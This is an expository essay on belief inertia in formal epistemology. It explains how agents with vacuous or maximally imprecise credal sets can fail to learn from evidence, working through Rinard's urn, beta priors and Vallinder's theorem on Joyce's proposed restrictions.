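# Belief inertia: can an agent with maximally imprecise credences learn from evidence?

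## What are imprecise credences, and what is a vacuous prior?

Belief inertia is a problem in formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that uses mathematics to study rational belief. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with no evidence about a claim shouldn't assign it a single probability, but should have a degree of belief spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. The objection is that such a belief may not change at all, however much evidence comes in. According to Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, the philosopher Isaac Levi noticed the difficulty in 1980 and the statistician Peter Walley discussed it in 1991. Philosophers have returned to it in a run of papers since 2010. Much depends on which spread-out belief a person has, and the literature often uses the same terms for quite different ones, so the definitions need care.

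### Precise credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the classical Bayesian view, a rational person has a precise credence in every proposition she can entertain, and a single probability function represents all her credences. A probability function assigns every proposition a value of at least 0, assigns every logical truth a value of 1, and, if two propositions can't both be true, assigns "one or the other" the sum of their values.

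Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for learning. Someone who learns E, and nothing else, should set her new credence in H to her old credence in H given E, which is her old credence in "H and E" divided by her old credence in E. Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an experimenter who starts with credence 0.5 in a hypothesis H, credence 0.2 that the experiment will produce result E, and credence 0.9 in H given E. Her credence in "H and E" must be 0.18, since 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. If she sees E, her credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the experiment doesn't produce E, it falls to 0.4.

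Bayes' rule reaches the same answer from how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / [p(E | H) × p(H) + p(E | not-H) × p(not-H)]

In the experimenter's case, E has probability 0.36 if H is true and 0.04 if H is false. E is nine times as probable if H is true as if H is false, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, which is again a credence of 0.9.

### Three urns

All this needs a starting credence, or prior, and it isn't obvious where a person with hardly any evidence should get one. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder (2018) illustrates the difficulty by asking, for each of three urns, how confident a person should be that a marble drawn at random will be black. Each urn holds a hundred marbles. The first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. The person knows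 nothing about the colours in the third.

For the half-and-half urn, almost everyone says 0.5, though a hardcore subjectivist, who allows any credences that obey the probability axioms, may refuse even that. For the black-and-white urn, many people would also say 0.5, usually because of the principle of indifference, on which you should give possibilities equal credence if you have no reason to think one likelier than another. For the urn of unknown colours, the principle gives conflicting answers. If the possibilities are "black" and "not black", it gives black 1/2. If they are the eleven basic colour terms of English, it gives black 1/11. Nothing the person knows about the urn favours one list over the other.

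The problem arises for lengths and areas as well as colour words. Bradley discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. Indifference over side length gives credence 1/2 that the next box will have sides of no more than 1 metre. A box meets that condition exactly when each face has an area of no more than 1 square metre. Face areas run up to 4 square metres, so indifference over face area gives the same claim a credence of 1/4.

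James Joyce, the philosopher whose version of imprecision Vallinder examines, thinks finding a privileged way of dividing up the possibilities, as people have done for particular puzzles, would leave the main problem unsolved. Even if indifference always gave one answer, it would give the black-and-white urn the same 0.5 as the half-and-half urn, although the person knows the make-up of only the half-and-half urn. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, quotes Joyce's conclusion that the right response to incomplete evidence is not to assign precise probabilities at all.

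The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that defenders of precision can reply by pointing to how easily a credence changes. Someone who has credence 0.5 in heads after watching a hundred tosses of a coin will barely react to the next toss, whereas someone with the same credence who has watched none may react a lot. So a single probability function can represent how much evidence lies behind a credence, through its conditional probabilities. I think this answers the complaint that the two 0.5s are indistinguishable, but it doesn't show that 0.5 was the right place to start, and for the urn of unknown colours 1/11 remains just as well supported.

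### Sets of probability functions

The imprecise alternative is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, which van Fraassen called a representor and Levi called a credal set. The functions in the set are its members, and the values they give to a proposition make up that proposition's spread. Some authors think rational people may have imprecise beliefs, while others, including Joyce, think they must when the evidence doesn't justify anything more precise. For the half-and-half urn, every member gives black 0.5, so the spread is just 0.5. For the urn of unknown colours, the spread might run from 0 to 1.

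A person may know her own mind perfectly well and still have no exact credence in rain next Tuesday, because her opinion isn't that specific. The representor models that unspecific opinion and shouldn't be read as a list of candidates for one true credence that she can't quite identify by introspection. Levi insisted on this difference.

The standard updating rule conditionalizes each member of the representor separately. Suppose a representor has three members, which assign H probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and E is nine times as probable given H as given its negation on all three, as in the experimenter's case. After learning E, the probabilities of H are about 0.69, 0.90 and 0.97. They are higher and closer together, as one would hope after good evidence.

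If a function in the set gives the evidence E probability 0, its credences given E are undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by 0. The standard rule drops any such function when the person learns E. For example, a function that gives heads probability 0 is dropped if the coin lands heads. A function that gives the *hypothesis* probability 0 but the evidence a positive probability stays in the set, and its probability for the hypothesis stays at 0. Vallinder mentions two other ways to handle the problem. One could exclude functions that give probability 0 to anything the person regards as possible, or take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division.

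### What a person with a representor believes

Many of the functions in a person's representor conflict, and the usual way to interpret them as one person's opinion borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. On that theory, a shade is determinately red if it counts as red on every acceptable way of making "red" precise. If it counts as red on only some of them, there is no determinate answer. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, applies the same test to belief. A claim about a person's beliefs is determinately true if it holds for every function in her representor, and indeterminate if it holds for some and fails for others.

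Rinard's example is the proposition that she will someday find a four-leafed clover. Some members of her set give this a credence of 0.09992 and others 0.10001, and there is no fact about which number is her credence. She still has definite opinions about the clover. She is more confident that a fair coin will land heads, so every member gives the clover less than 0.5. She is less confident that pigs fly, so every member gives the clover a higher credence than flying pigs.

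On this reading, two propositions can have the same spread even though the person is determinately more confident of one of them. Suppose a coin has unknown bias, and for every number x strictly between 0 and 1, the representor contains a function that treats the coin as having chance x of heads on each toss, independently of the other tosses. That function assigns x to heads on the first toss and x² to heads on both of the first two tosses. As x ranges over every value strictly between 0 and 1, so does x², so the two propositions have the same spread. But x is always greater than x², so every member assigns a higher probability to heads on the first toss than to heads on both. For example, one member assigns them 0.9 and 0.81, and another assigns them 0.1 and 0.01.

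The example needs the endpoints left out. In the usual notation, (0, 1) excludes 0 and 1, and [0, 1] includes them. If the set had a member with x = 1, that member would assign credence 1 to both propositions, and the person would be determinately at least as confident of the single head, but no longer determinately more confident of it.

So the spread is a summary, and it can leave out things the person definitely thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even simpler case. Heads and tails on one toss may both have the spread [0, 1], but the two spreads alone don't show that the values for heads and tails add up to 1 in every member.

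### Three ways to be ignorant

A maximally imprecise credence in a proposition has a spread of (0, 1) or [0, 1]. Joyce prefers to exclude the endpoints. Vallinder doubts that there is a good basis for excluding them, but points out that his objection works either way. The definition applies only to that proposition, so someone might have a maximally imprecise credence that a mystery coin will land heads and a credence of exactly 0.5 that an ordinary coin will.

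The vacuous prior is the representor that contains every probability function over the propositions in question. It gives the spread [0, 1] to every proposition that could be true or false, and to every such proposition conditional on any other that leaves it open. A person with this prior has no determinate opinions except those that follow from the probability axioms.

The near-ignorance prior lies between these. It is a representor that is maximally imprecise about certain propositions but doesn't contain every probability function. Two tosses of the mystery coin show how much it can differ from the vacuous prior. Suppose a person knows nothing about the coin's chance of heads, but assumes that the chance is the same on every toss and that the tosses don't influence each other. Her representor contains every way of distributing credence over the possible chances. Some of these put all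 the credence on a chance of 0, some on a chance of 1, and others on each value in between, so her spread for heads on the next toss is [0, 1].

If the chance of heads is x, two tosses produce a head and then a tail with probability x(1 − x), and a tail and then a head with the same probability. The probability of one head and one tail is therefore 2x(1 − x). This is 0.18 when x is 0.9 and 0.42 when x is 0.7, and it is never more than 1/2, its value for a fair coin. Each member's credence that the two tosses will differ is an average of these probabilities, weighted by that member's credences in the various chances, so it is also at most 1/2. Although the person is as ignorant as can be about a single toss, they still determinately think that two tosses are at least as likely to match as to differ.

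| Proposition | Spread if the tosses share one unknown chance | Spread on the vacuous prior |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Heads on both tosses | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| A head, then a tail | [0, 1/4] | [0, 1] |
| One head and one tail, in either order | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1] |
| Both tosses the same | [1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |

Bradley derives the limit of 1/2 from exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a probability function that treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable is always an average over the possible values of an unknown chance of heads. The series must be endless because a function can treat just two tosses as exchangeable without being such an average. Suppose a function gives two heads 0.01, two tails 0.01, a head then a tail 0.49, and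 a tail then a head 0.49. Order makes no difference over these two tosses, but the function gives one head and one tail a probability of 0.98, which no average over chances could do. This function would be reasonable for someone drawing two marbles, without putting the first one back, from a bag that almost certainly holds one black and one white, but it would be bizarre for coin tosses.

The vacuous prior contains this function and all the others. Bradley calls such functions anti-inductive. This one starts with 0.5 for heads on the second toss, and drops to 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, after heads on the first. Someone who takes the tosses to share one unknown chance has ruled out responding to a head this way, but someone with the vacuous prior hasn't, even though both have the same spread for heads.

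Bradley distinguishes complete ignorance from structured ignorance. In complete ignorance, a person has to form credences about A, B, C and D with no idea what the letters stand for or how they are related. In structured ignorance, she knows that A and B stand for heads on the first and second tosses of a mystery coin, and that C and D stand for tails on those tosses. She still doesn't know the coin's bias, but she knows a fair amount about how the four propositions are related.

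Writers on belief inertia don't always distinguish these states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prior "vacuous" when its spread for a single hypothesis is [0, 1], but by the definitions here that is only a maximally imprecise credence. Bradley makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that agents with maximally imprecise credences sometimes can't learn and that rational agents shouldn't have such credences. He argues that she seems to have near-ignorance priors in mind, and that agents with some of those priors can learn without difficulty.

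## Why does a credence spread from 0 to 1 fail to move?

Moss is right that agents with maximally imprecise credences sometimes can't learn, and anyone can check this by hand. Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green (H1) or exactly one tenth of them are (H2). A person knows only this about the urn. If ignorance calls for the widest possible spread, her credence in each hypothesis is spread over [0, 1]. Someone then draws marbles at random with replacement, and every marble drawn is green.

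Ten greens in a row are certain if H1 is true and have a probability of one in ten billion if H2 is true. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in H1 would now be almost sure of it. The person with the full spread still has exactly the spread she started with, and would after any number of green marbles.

### Rinard's urn, draw by draw

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The members of the person's representor differ as widely as possible about H1, but they agree on the likelihoods because the contents of the urn fix the chances. The Principal Principle requires, roughly, that someone who knows the objective chance of an event match their credence to it. So every member gives a green draw a probability of 1 given H1 and 1/10 given H2.

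By Bayes' rule, a member that starts with credence r in H1 has this credence after k green draws:

r / [r + (1 − r)/10ᵏ]

The arithmetic is easier in odds, since each green marble multiplies a member's odds on H1 by ten. Here are five of the members.

| Prior credence in H1 | After one green marble | After ten green marbles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.9999999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99999999 |
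| about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 |
| about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

The credence rises along every row, but the last column still contains 0.5, 0.01 and 10⁻¹⁰. The member that started at 0.5 now assigns H1 a credence very close to 1, and a member that started at about 10⁻¹⁰ is now at 0.5. Another that started at about 10⁻²⁰ is now at about 10⁻¹⁰. This pattern continues without end because the representor has a member at every number between 0 and 1, however small.

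Rinard raises the number of draws to four billion. She argues that a person who has seen that many green marbles and nothing else should at least be more confident of H1 than of H2, which would require every member to be above 0.5. But one member started at a decimal point followed by nearly four billion zeros and a 1. That member has only just reached 0.5, and infinitely many others are below it.

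The person's expectations about the next marble don't change either. A member with credence r in H1 gives the next marble a probability of 0.1 + 0.9r of being green, so her spread for "the next marble will be green" runs from 0.1 to 1 both before the first draw and after the four-billionth.

In this case the full representor shows no progress either, even though a spread is only a summary of it. A member's credence in H1 determines its credence in every proposition about future draws. So if the values for H1 cover the same range as before, everything the person determinately believes about the urn's contents and future draws is also unchanged. Apart from her memories of the marbles, she is in the same state as someone who has just walked up to the urn.

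### The proof for any hypothesis and any evidence

The result doesn't depend on Rinard's numbers. Let H be any hypothesis and E any evidence, and suppose that all the members agree on the likelihoods: E has probability *a* given H and probability *b* given not-H, and both are above 0. A member with prior r moves to

f(r) = *a*r / [*a*r + *b*(1 − r)]

Suppose the spread for H is (0, 1). If r lies strictly between 0 and 1, both terms in the denominator are positive, so f(r) also lies strictly between 0 and 1. No member leaves the interval. It remains to show that no gaps open up inside it. Take any number s strictly between 0 and 1, and look for the member that ends up there. It is the one whose prior was

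r = *b*s / [*b*s + *a*(1 − s)]

This number is also strictly between 0 and 1, so some member of the representor has it as a prior. For that member, *ar* and *b*(1 − *r*) are in the ratio *s* to 1 − *s*, so *f*(*r*) = *s*. Since *s* could be any number in (0, 1), the members' credences still fill the whole interval after the evidence.

The evidence E can be a single draw or the complete record of four billion draws, because the proof uses only the probability of the whole record if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter argument for [0, 1]. Updating leaves a credence of 0 at 0 and a credence of 1 at 1, and the function f from prior to posterior credence is continuous, so the updated credences still include every value between 0 and 1.

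In *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Peden correctly attributes the inertia of [0, 1] to its members at 0 and 1, which the evidence doesn't move, so the ends of the spread stay where they are. But the open interval (0, 1) doesn't solve the problem, as Rinard points out. None of its members is certain of H or of not-H, and all of them rise when the evidence favours H, but together they still fill the same interval.

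A logarithmic scale makes this less strange. Each member's score is the base-10 logarithm of its odds on H1, so even odds score 0, ten to one in favour scores 1, a hundred to one in favour scores 2, and ten to one against scores −1. Each green marble adds 1 to every member's score. The scores of the members of the open interval fill a line that is infinite in both directions. Drawing any number of green marbles raises every score, but the scores still fill the whole line, so the set of credences stays the same.

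The spread would move if it had a lowest and a highest score. Suppose the person had started with a spread of [0.01, 0.99] for H1, which runs from about −2 to 2 on the scale. Ten green marbles would move it to about 8 to 12, so every member would have a credence of at least 0.99999999. The failure to learn in Rinard's urn therefore comes entirely from the lack of a lowest score. It is harder to say whether a person with no evidence is entitled to start at 0.01 rather than some other number. A narrower starting spread is also not always enough for coins, because each toss may shift different members by different amounts.

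Vallinder suggests that someone determinately regards E as favouring H if every credence function in her set assigns H a higher probability given E than without it. By that test, the person with the open interval determinately regards each green marble as evidence for H1, and she would have agreed to this before the first draw. She has a definite view of how strongly each marble supports H1, but no view about how probable H1 was to begin with.

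The proof works only if the members agree on the likelihoods, and with a coin of unknown bias they usually don't. Let H be "the next toss will land heads" and let E be a run of earlier heads. The probability of E given H depends on how a member divides its credence among the possible biases, and different members divide it differently. In such cases, knowing that the spread is (0, 1) isn't enough to tell whether the person can learn. We also need to know which functions are in the set.

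### Why the vacuous prior does even worse

The agent in Rinard's example doesn't have a vacuous prior, since she agrees with everyone else about how an all-green urn behaves. The members of the vacuous prior disagree even about that, so its inertia is stronger. If E is compatible with both H and not-H, then for every number r from 0 to 1, some member of the vacuous prior has a credence of exactly r in H given E.

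We can prove this by constructing the member. Since E is compatible with both H and not-H, there is a possible situation in which E and H are both true and another in which E is true and H is false. The member assigns probability r to the first, 1 − r to the second, and 0 to everything else. This assignment obeys the probability axioms, so the vacuous prior contains it. It gives E a probability of 1, so its credence in H is r both before and after E is learned.

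Less dogmatic functions would work just as well as these, which treat the evidence as certain before it arrives. If E might also have been false, whether or not H is true, then for any prior q strictly between 0 and 1, and any r, some function in the vacuous prior starts with credence q in H and moves to r on learning E. This function gives E a small probability, divided between H and not-H in the ratio r to 1 − r. It divides the remaining probability, which belongs to not-E, so that the total for H is q. For instance, among the functions that start with a credence of 0.5 in H, the same evidence moves one to 0.99, leaves another at 0.5 and moves another to 0.01.

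The anti-inductive prior from the two-toss example is a function of this kind. Bradley's *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* gives the general recipe. For a small number ε, which was 0.02 in that example, two heads and two tails each get probability ε/2, and the two mixed sequences each get (1 − ε)/2. The credence in heads on the second toss is then ε/2 + (1 − ε)/2, which is 1/2 whatever ε is. After heads on the first toss, it is ε/2 divided by 1/2, which is ε. If ε is one in a million, seeing the first toss land heads would move a person with this prior from a credence of 1/2 in heads on the second toss to near-certainty of tails.

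The axioms don't require ε to be small. If ε is 1/2, the first toss has no bearing on the second. If ε is 0.9, a head on the first toss raises the credence in a second head to 0.9, as it might for someone who suspects that the coin has two identical faces. The vacuous prior contains the function for every ε from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, all of these functions assign 0.5 to a head on the second. After a head on the first, their credences in a second head range from 0 to 1. A representor containing only these functions would therefore go from a precise 0.5 to [0, 1]. This widening in response to evidence is called dilation. The vacuous prior also contains these functions, but its spread was already [0, 1], so it doesn't change.

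More tosses don't help because, as Bradley notes, one can construct anti-inductive priors for longer sequences too. After a long run of heads, some members of the credal set give another head a credence close to 1, others close to 0, and the rest cover everything in between. Bradley compares this to having an inductive sceptic among one's advisers: someone who can't rule out the sceptic's way of responding to evidence can't expect to learn from that evidence.

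After the person learns E, her representor contains exactly the probability functions that give E a probability of 1. Every updated function gives E a probability of 1, and every function that does so was already in the vacuous prior and is unchanged by conditionalizing on E. The new representor is therefore another vacuous prior, over the possibilities that E leaves open. She has ruled out whatever the evidence contradicts but is as ignorant as before about everything else, and her next piece of evidence will have the same kind of effect.

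### What does move the spread?

In Rinard's urn, a single white marble would collapse the spread for H1 to 0, although four billion green marbles couldn't narrow it. A white marble has probability 0 if H1 is true, so the condition that both likelihoods are above 0 fails. Every member of the set with a credence below 1 in H1 drops to 0. If the set has a member at exactly 1, that member gave the white marble probability 0, and the updating rule discards it.

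Evidence that entails a hypothesis has the opposite effect. Draws with replacement never entail H1, since a long run of greens is always possible by luck even if only a tenth of the marbles are green. But if the person knows how many marbles the urn holds and sets each one aside as she draws it, then once she has set aside more than a tenth of them, all green, H2 must be false and every remaining member gives H1 a credence of 1. Peden considers an alien coin of unfamiliar dimensions that might always roll onto the same side. He holds that entailment and contradiction are the only exceptions in this case, so even a huge sample of tosses that all landed on one side would leave the credence about the next toss maximally imprecise.

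Vallinder adds knowledge of objective chances. Suppose that every member obeys the Principal Principle, and the person learns that a coin's chance of heads is 0.7. Every remaining member then has credence 0.7 in heads. If she learns only that the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.8, her spread shrinks to within those limits. A member that began with credence 0 or 1 in heads must have assigned probability 0 to a chance of 0.7, because otherwise its credence in heads would have been strictly between 0 and 1. The updating rule discards members that assigned the evidence probability 0.

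People usually learn a coin's chance of heads by counting how often it lands heads, but an agent with this sort of spread can't infer the chance from the count. With the vacuous prior, even being told the chance doesn't help. "The chance of heads is 0.7" is compatible with both heads and tails, so by the proof above the spread for heads stays at [0, 1]. This happens because the vacuous prior includes probability functions that ignore chances altogether.

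The spread can also lose its endpoints when the updating rule discards members. Peden credits an anonymous referee with a case in which every member treats the tosses of a coin as independent. The case works if each member also gives every toss the same probability of heads, x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. When the coin lands heads, the member with x = 0 drops out because it gave heads probability 0, and the spread for the next toss goes from [0, 1] to (0, 1]. A later tail would also remove the member with x = 1, leaving (0, 1).

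After that the spread never changes again, but for a different reason than in Rinard's urn, where every function in the set responds to every marble. The functions responsible here don't respond to the tosses at all, because a function that treats tosses as independent keeps its credence at x after any number of heads. The near-ignorance prior for the mystery coin contains all of these functions, and they are enough to keep the spread for the next toss at (0, 1) after any mixture of heads and tails. Removing them may not be enough to fix this, since Vallinder proves that a set can remain stuck even if every function in it responds to the tosses.

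### Who noticed the problem, and when?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Levi's discussion in chapter 13 of his 1980 book. Walley didn't find the problem alarming (*Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, 1991, p. 93). He wrote that a vacuous prior about a statistical quantity leads to vacuous conclusions about it, which seemed to him appropriate for such a trivial state of uncertainty. He added that priors *close* to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions, so a statistician with a practical problem could use one of those instead.

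The problem mattered more to philosophers, because some held that a rational person with no evidence must have the full spread. Brian Weatherson, for example, argued in *The Bayesian and the Dogmatist* (2007) that someone with no empirical information should have a spread of [0, 1] for every proposition that isn't certain a priori. Rinard credits him with noticing that such a person sometimes can't learn, and reports that this was part of his reason for rejecting the rule of conditionalizing each member separately.

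Joyce discussed the problem in 2010 while defending imprecise credences, using a coin of unknown bias, and was willing to accept the result. Roger White pressed it as an objection the same year. Rinard presented the urn example in 2013, along with a separate argument against the full spread based on comparisons of confidence. Her example has the advantage of needing only two hypotheses and two likelihoods. Joyce's coin requires considering every way of distributing credence over infinitely many possible biases, so it is easy to suspect that some peculiar distribution causes the problem. In the urn example, the problem comes only from very low priors.

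In *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, Xu (2025) argues that if belief inertia is possible, the same evidence can leave a person with different beliefs depending on whether they receive it before or after becoming aware of a possibility that had never occurred to them.

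## Does the problem disappear if every member of the set can learn?

A person's spread for heads can stay at (0, 1) even if every function in her set responds sensibly to the tosses. In the examples so far, belief inertia could be blamed on functions that don't. The vacuous prior contains anti-inductive functions, on which a head makes tails more likely on the next toss. The near-ignorance prior for the mystery coin contains functions on which the tosses are independent, so the credence in heads never changes.

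### Beta priors

Suppose, as before, that the person thinks every toss of the mystery coin has the same unknown chance of heads. Each member of her representor distributes credence over the possible chances from 0 to 1, and we can draw this distribution as a curve called a density. The area under the curve between two values is the member's credence that the chance of heads lies between them. The member's credence in heads on the next toss is the average of the possible chances, weighted by the height of the curve.

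Beta priors are a family of these curves, and two positive numbers, α and β, fix each one. One can think of α and β as the numbers of heads and tails in a run of imaginary earlier tosses, though they needn't be whole numbers. The height of the curve at chance x is proportional to

xᵅ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹

If the chance of heads is x, a particular sequence of h heads and t tails has probability xʰ(1 − x)ᵗ. Conditionalizing on that sequence multiplies the height of the curve at x by this probability and rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1. The result is another beta distribution, with parameters α + h and β + t. In effect, conditionalizing adds the real tosses to the imaginary ones, and the member's new credence in heads is the proportion of heads in the total.

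Bradley describes the same curves with two other numbers, which Walley also used. The prior mean γ is α/(α + β), the member's starting credence in heads. The prior weight λ is α + β, the number of imaginary tosses behind that credence. After h heads in n real tosses, the member's credence in heads on the next toss is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

The flat curve, which treats all chances alike, has α = β = 1, so its prior mean is 1/2 and its prior weight is 2. Ten heads in a row raise its mean from 1/2 to 11/12. For a member with the same prior mean and a prior weight of 1,000, the mean rises only to 510/1,010, or about 0.505. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "continuum of inductive methods" for a single property consists of the beta priors with the prior mean γ fixed at 1/2 and the prior weight λ free to vary. Bradley says λ measures how quickly someone jumps to conclusions, and thinks this may be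 a matter of taste.

No beta prior is anti-inductive, because observing a head always raises the credence in another head. Every beta prior also gives the tosses some weight, since λ is always finite.

### Each member gets there in the end

The formula makes a member's credence an average of its starting credence and the observed frequency of heads, h/n. The frequency counts for n/(λ + n) of the average and the starting credence for λ/(λ + n). So the gap between the member's credence and the frequency is

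λ(γ − h/n) / (λ + n)

For any particular member, λ is fixed, so the gap shrinks towards zero as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the frequency tends to the true chance of heads with probability 1. Every beta prior therefore converges on the true chance, whatever its starting credence and however large its prior weight.

Bradley calls this property "almost sure correctness in the limit", and he adds that it depends on the person's assumptions about the coin as well as her credences. If the coin's chance of heads changed from one toss to the next, the frequency of heads might not settle on an informative value.

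A member with a large prior weight can take a very long time to converge. Suppose the coin lands heads exactly half the time, and a member's initial credence in heads is 0.9. If its prior weight is λ, its credence comes within 0.01 of 0.5 after 39λ tosses. That is 78 tosses for a prior weight of 2, 39,000 for a weight of 1,000, and 39 million for a weight of a million.

### The whole set does not

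Now suppose the person's representor contains every beta prior, with any mean strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive weight. Here is how four members that start with a credence of 0.94 in heads change as a coin lands heads exactly half the time.

| Prior weight λ | After 1,000 tosses | After 1 million tosses | After 1 billion tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
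| 10 million | 0.940 | 0.900 | 0.504 |
| 10 billion | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.900 |

The credence falls towards 0.5 along every row. But after any number of tosses, the representor still has members further down the column whose credences have hardly moved. The table would need more rows to show them for a trillion tosses. As Bradley explains, for any fixed evidence, a member's credence approaches its starting credence γ as λ grows. Since γ can be anything between 0 and 1, the credences after the evidence still cover (0, 1).

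Removing the functions that treat the tosses as independent therefore achieves little. A beta prior with an enormous λ behaves almost exactly like one of them over any number of tosses a person could watch, and the set still contains beta priors as close to them as you like.

The beta priors in the set converge pointwise on the true chance, but not uniformly. Pointwise convergence means that, for each member and each margin of error, there is some number of tosses after which that member stays within the margin. Different members may need different numbers. Uniform convergence requires that, for each margin of error, a single number of tosses is enough for all of them. The beta priors don't meet this requirement because the number of tosses needed grows with λ, and λ has no maximum.

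If the set has infinitely many members, the first might learn from the evidence on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. Every member would eventually learn, but on any given day some would not yet have done so. The person's spread of credences for heads depends on those remaining members.

The problem couldn't arise if the representor had only finitely many members. A person with a million beta priors could work out how many tosses it would take to bring each one close to the truth. The largest of those numbers would be enough for all of them.

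Vallinder uses the same contrast to argue that inertia is a worse problem for imprecise credences than for precise ones. Someone with a precise credence can pick a single beta prior that responds very slowly to evidence, but enough tosses will still move her credence towards the right answer. Someone whose representor contains all the beta priors never converges on that answer, however many tosses she sees. I think this is right, although a person with a precise credence and a prior weight of 10 billion would need billions of tosses before her credence moved much.

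The person with every beta prior learns something from the tosses, unlike the person at Rinard's urn. If a member of her set has weight λ, a head on the next toss would leave its credence in heads on the toss after that higher than a tail would, by 1/(λ + 1). Before the first toss, the set includes members with every value of this difference between 0 and 1. After 1,000 tosses, every member's weight is above 1,000, so the difference is less than 1/1,001 for all of them. The person now determinately thinks that she would learn almost nothing from the next toss, even though she still has no view about how likely heads is.

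### Joyce's suggestion

Joyce (2010) mentions that people who want their spread to shrink might repair the problem by placing two restrictions on the set's members.

The first removes any member that gives no credence to some range of chances. A member that puts all its credence on chances between 0.8 and 1, for example, could never come to think that the coin is fair. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, nearly all its credence would be on chances close to 0.8, and further tosses with the same proportion of heads would move it even closer to 0.8.

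The second restriction requires every starting credence in heads to lie in some interval (c⁻, c⁺), with c⁻ above 0 and c⁺ below 1, such as (0.05, 0.95). This removes members that are nearly certain of heads or nearly certain of tails before the first toss.

After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the remaining members are supposed to be close to 0.5. Joyce doesn't endorse the repair, because he thinks beliefs shouldn't go beyond the evidence, and a person with no evidence about the coin has no grounds for removing the others. But many people have had similar ideas. Bradley lists Rinard, Aidan Lyon, Daniel Lassiter, and Clinton Castro and Casey Hart among those who have suggested getting rid of extreme starting credences.

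Restricting the set is reasonable to try, because in Rinard's urn a limit on the starting credences is enough to let the person learn. For the coin, the first restriction removes the members that could never reach the true chance. But that only guarantees pointwise convergence, which the beta priors already had.

### Vallinder's theorem

Vallinder proves that the two restrictions aren't enough. His Theorem 1 concerns any number of tosses n, any number of heads h among them, any interval (c⁻, c⁺) with c⁻ above 0 and c⁺ below 1, and any target credence c₀ inside that interval. For every such choice, there is a density that meets three conditions:

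1. its starting credence in heads lies in (c⁻, c⁺);
2. its credence in heads after the evidence is exactly c₀;
3. it gives some credence to every range of chances.

Conditions 1 and 3 are Joyce's two restrictions. Condition 2 is the problem, because c₀ can be any number in the interval, however the tosses came out.

Vallinder proves the theorem with beta priors and writes the proof in terms of α and β, but the argument is a little shorter with γ and λ.

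Every beta prior satisfies condition 3. Its curve is above zero at every chance strictly between 0 and 1, so every range of chances gets some credence.

To meet condition 2, set the updated credence equal to the target:

(γλ + h) / (λ + n) = c₀

Solving for the prior mean gives

γ = c₀ + (c₀n − h)/λ

We still have to meet condition 1, which requires this γ to lie in (c⁻, c⁺). The evidence and the target fix c₀n − h, but we can choose λ. As λ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and γ approaches c₀. Since c₀ lies strictly inside the interval, a large enough λ puts γ inside it too, which completes the proof.

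Suppose 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads and starting credences are limited to (0.05, 0.95). Here c₀n − h is 900 − 500 = 400, so a member that ends up at 0.9 must have a starting credence γ of 0.9 + 400/λ. This is below 0.95 as long as λ is more than 8,000. If λ is 10,000, then γ is 0.94 and the member is the Beta(9400, 600) prior. Its credence moves from 0.94 to 9,900/11,000, which is exactly 0.9.

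This member, shown in the second row of the table, can learn. After a million tosses, half of them heads, its credence will be about 0.504. But the member in the third row, which has a prior weight of 10 million, will have a credence of 0.9 after the same tosses. The proof uses a different member for each body of evidence, so it doesn't depend on any member whose credence never changes.

Beta(9400, 600) satisfies Joyce's first restriction only technically, because its density is about 10²⁰²⁵ times as high at a chance of 0.94 as at a chance of 0.5. A particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails is about 10³²³ times as probable if the chance is 0.5 as if it is 0.94. Those tosses are overwhelming evidence by any normal standard, but they are far too weak to offset the difference in prior density.

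So the coin poses the same problem as the urn. In Rinard's urn example, some members start with extremely low credences in the all-green hypothesis, and a limit on starting credences removes those members. With the coin, a starting credence in heads is an average over all the possible chances, so a member can satisfy a limit on that average and still give extremely low credence to the chances near 0.5. Joyce's first restriction requires only that the credence in those chances be above zero, so it could be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

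### Weak inertia

Vallinder concludes that the coin example has two separate problems, maximal imprecision and inertia, and that Joyce's repair deals only with the first. The person no longer starts with a spread of (0, 1), but whatever spread she starts with, every value in it remains after the evidence.

This is weak inertia, in which the spread after the evidence always contains the spread before it, even when the earlier spread was narrower than (0, 1). It is less severe than keeping exactly the same spread forever, because the spread can gain values. But the person can never estimate the chance of heads more precisely than she did before seeing any tosses.

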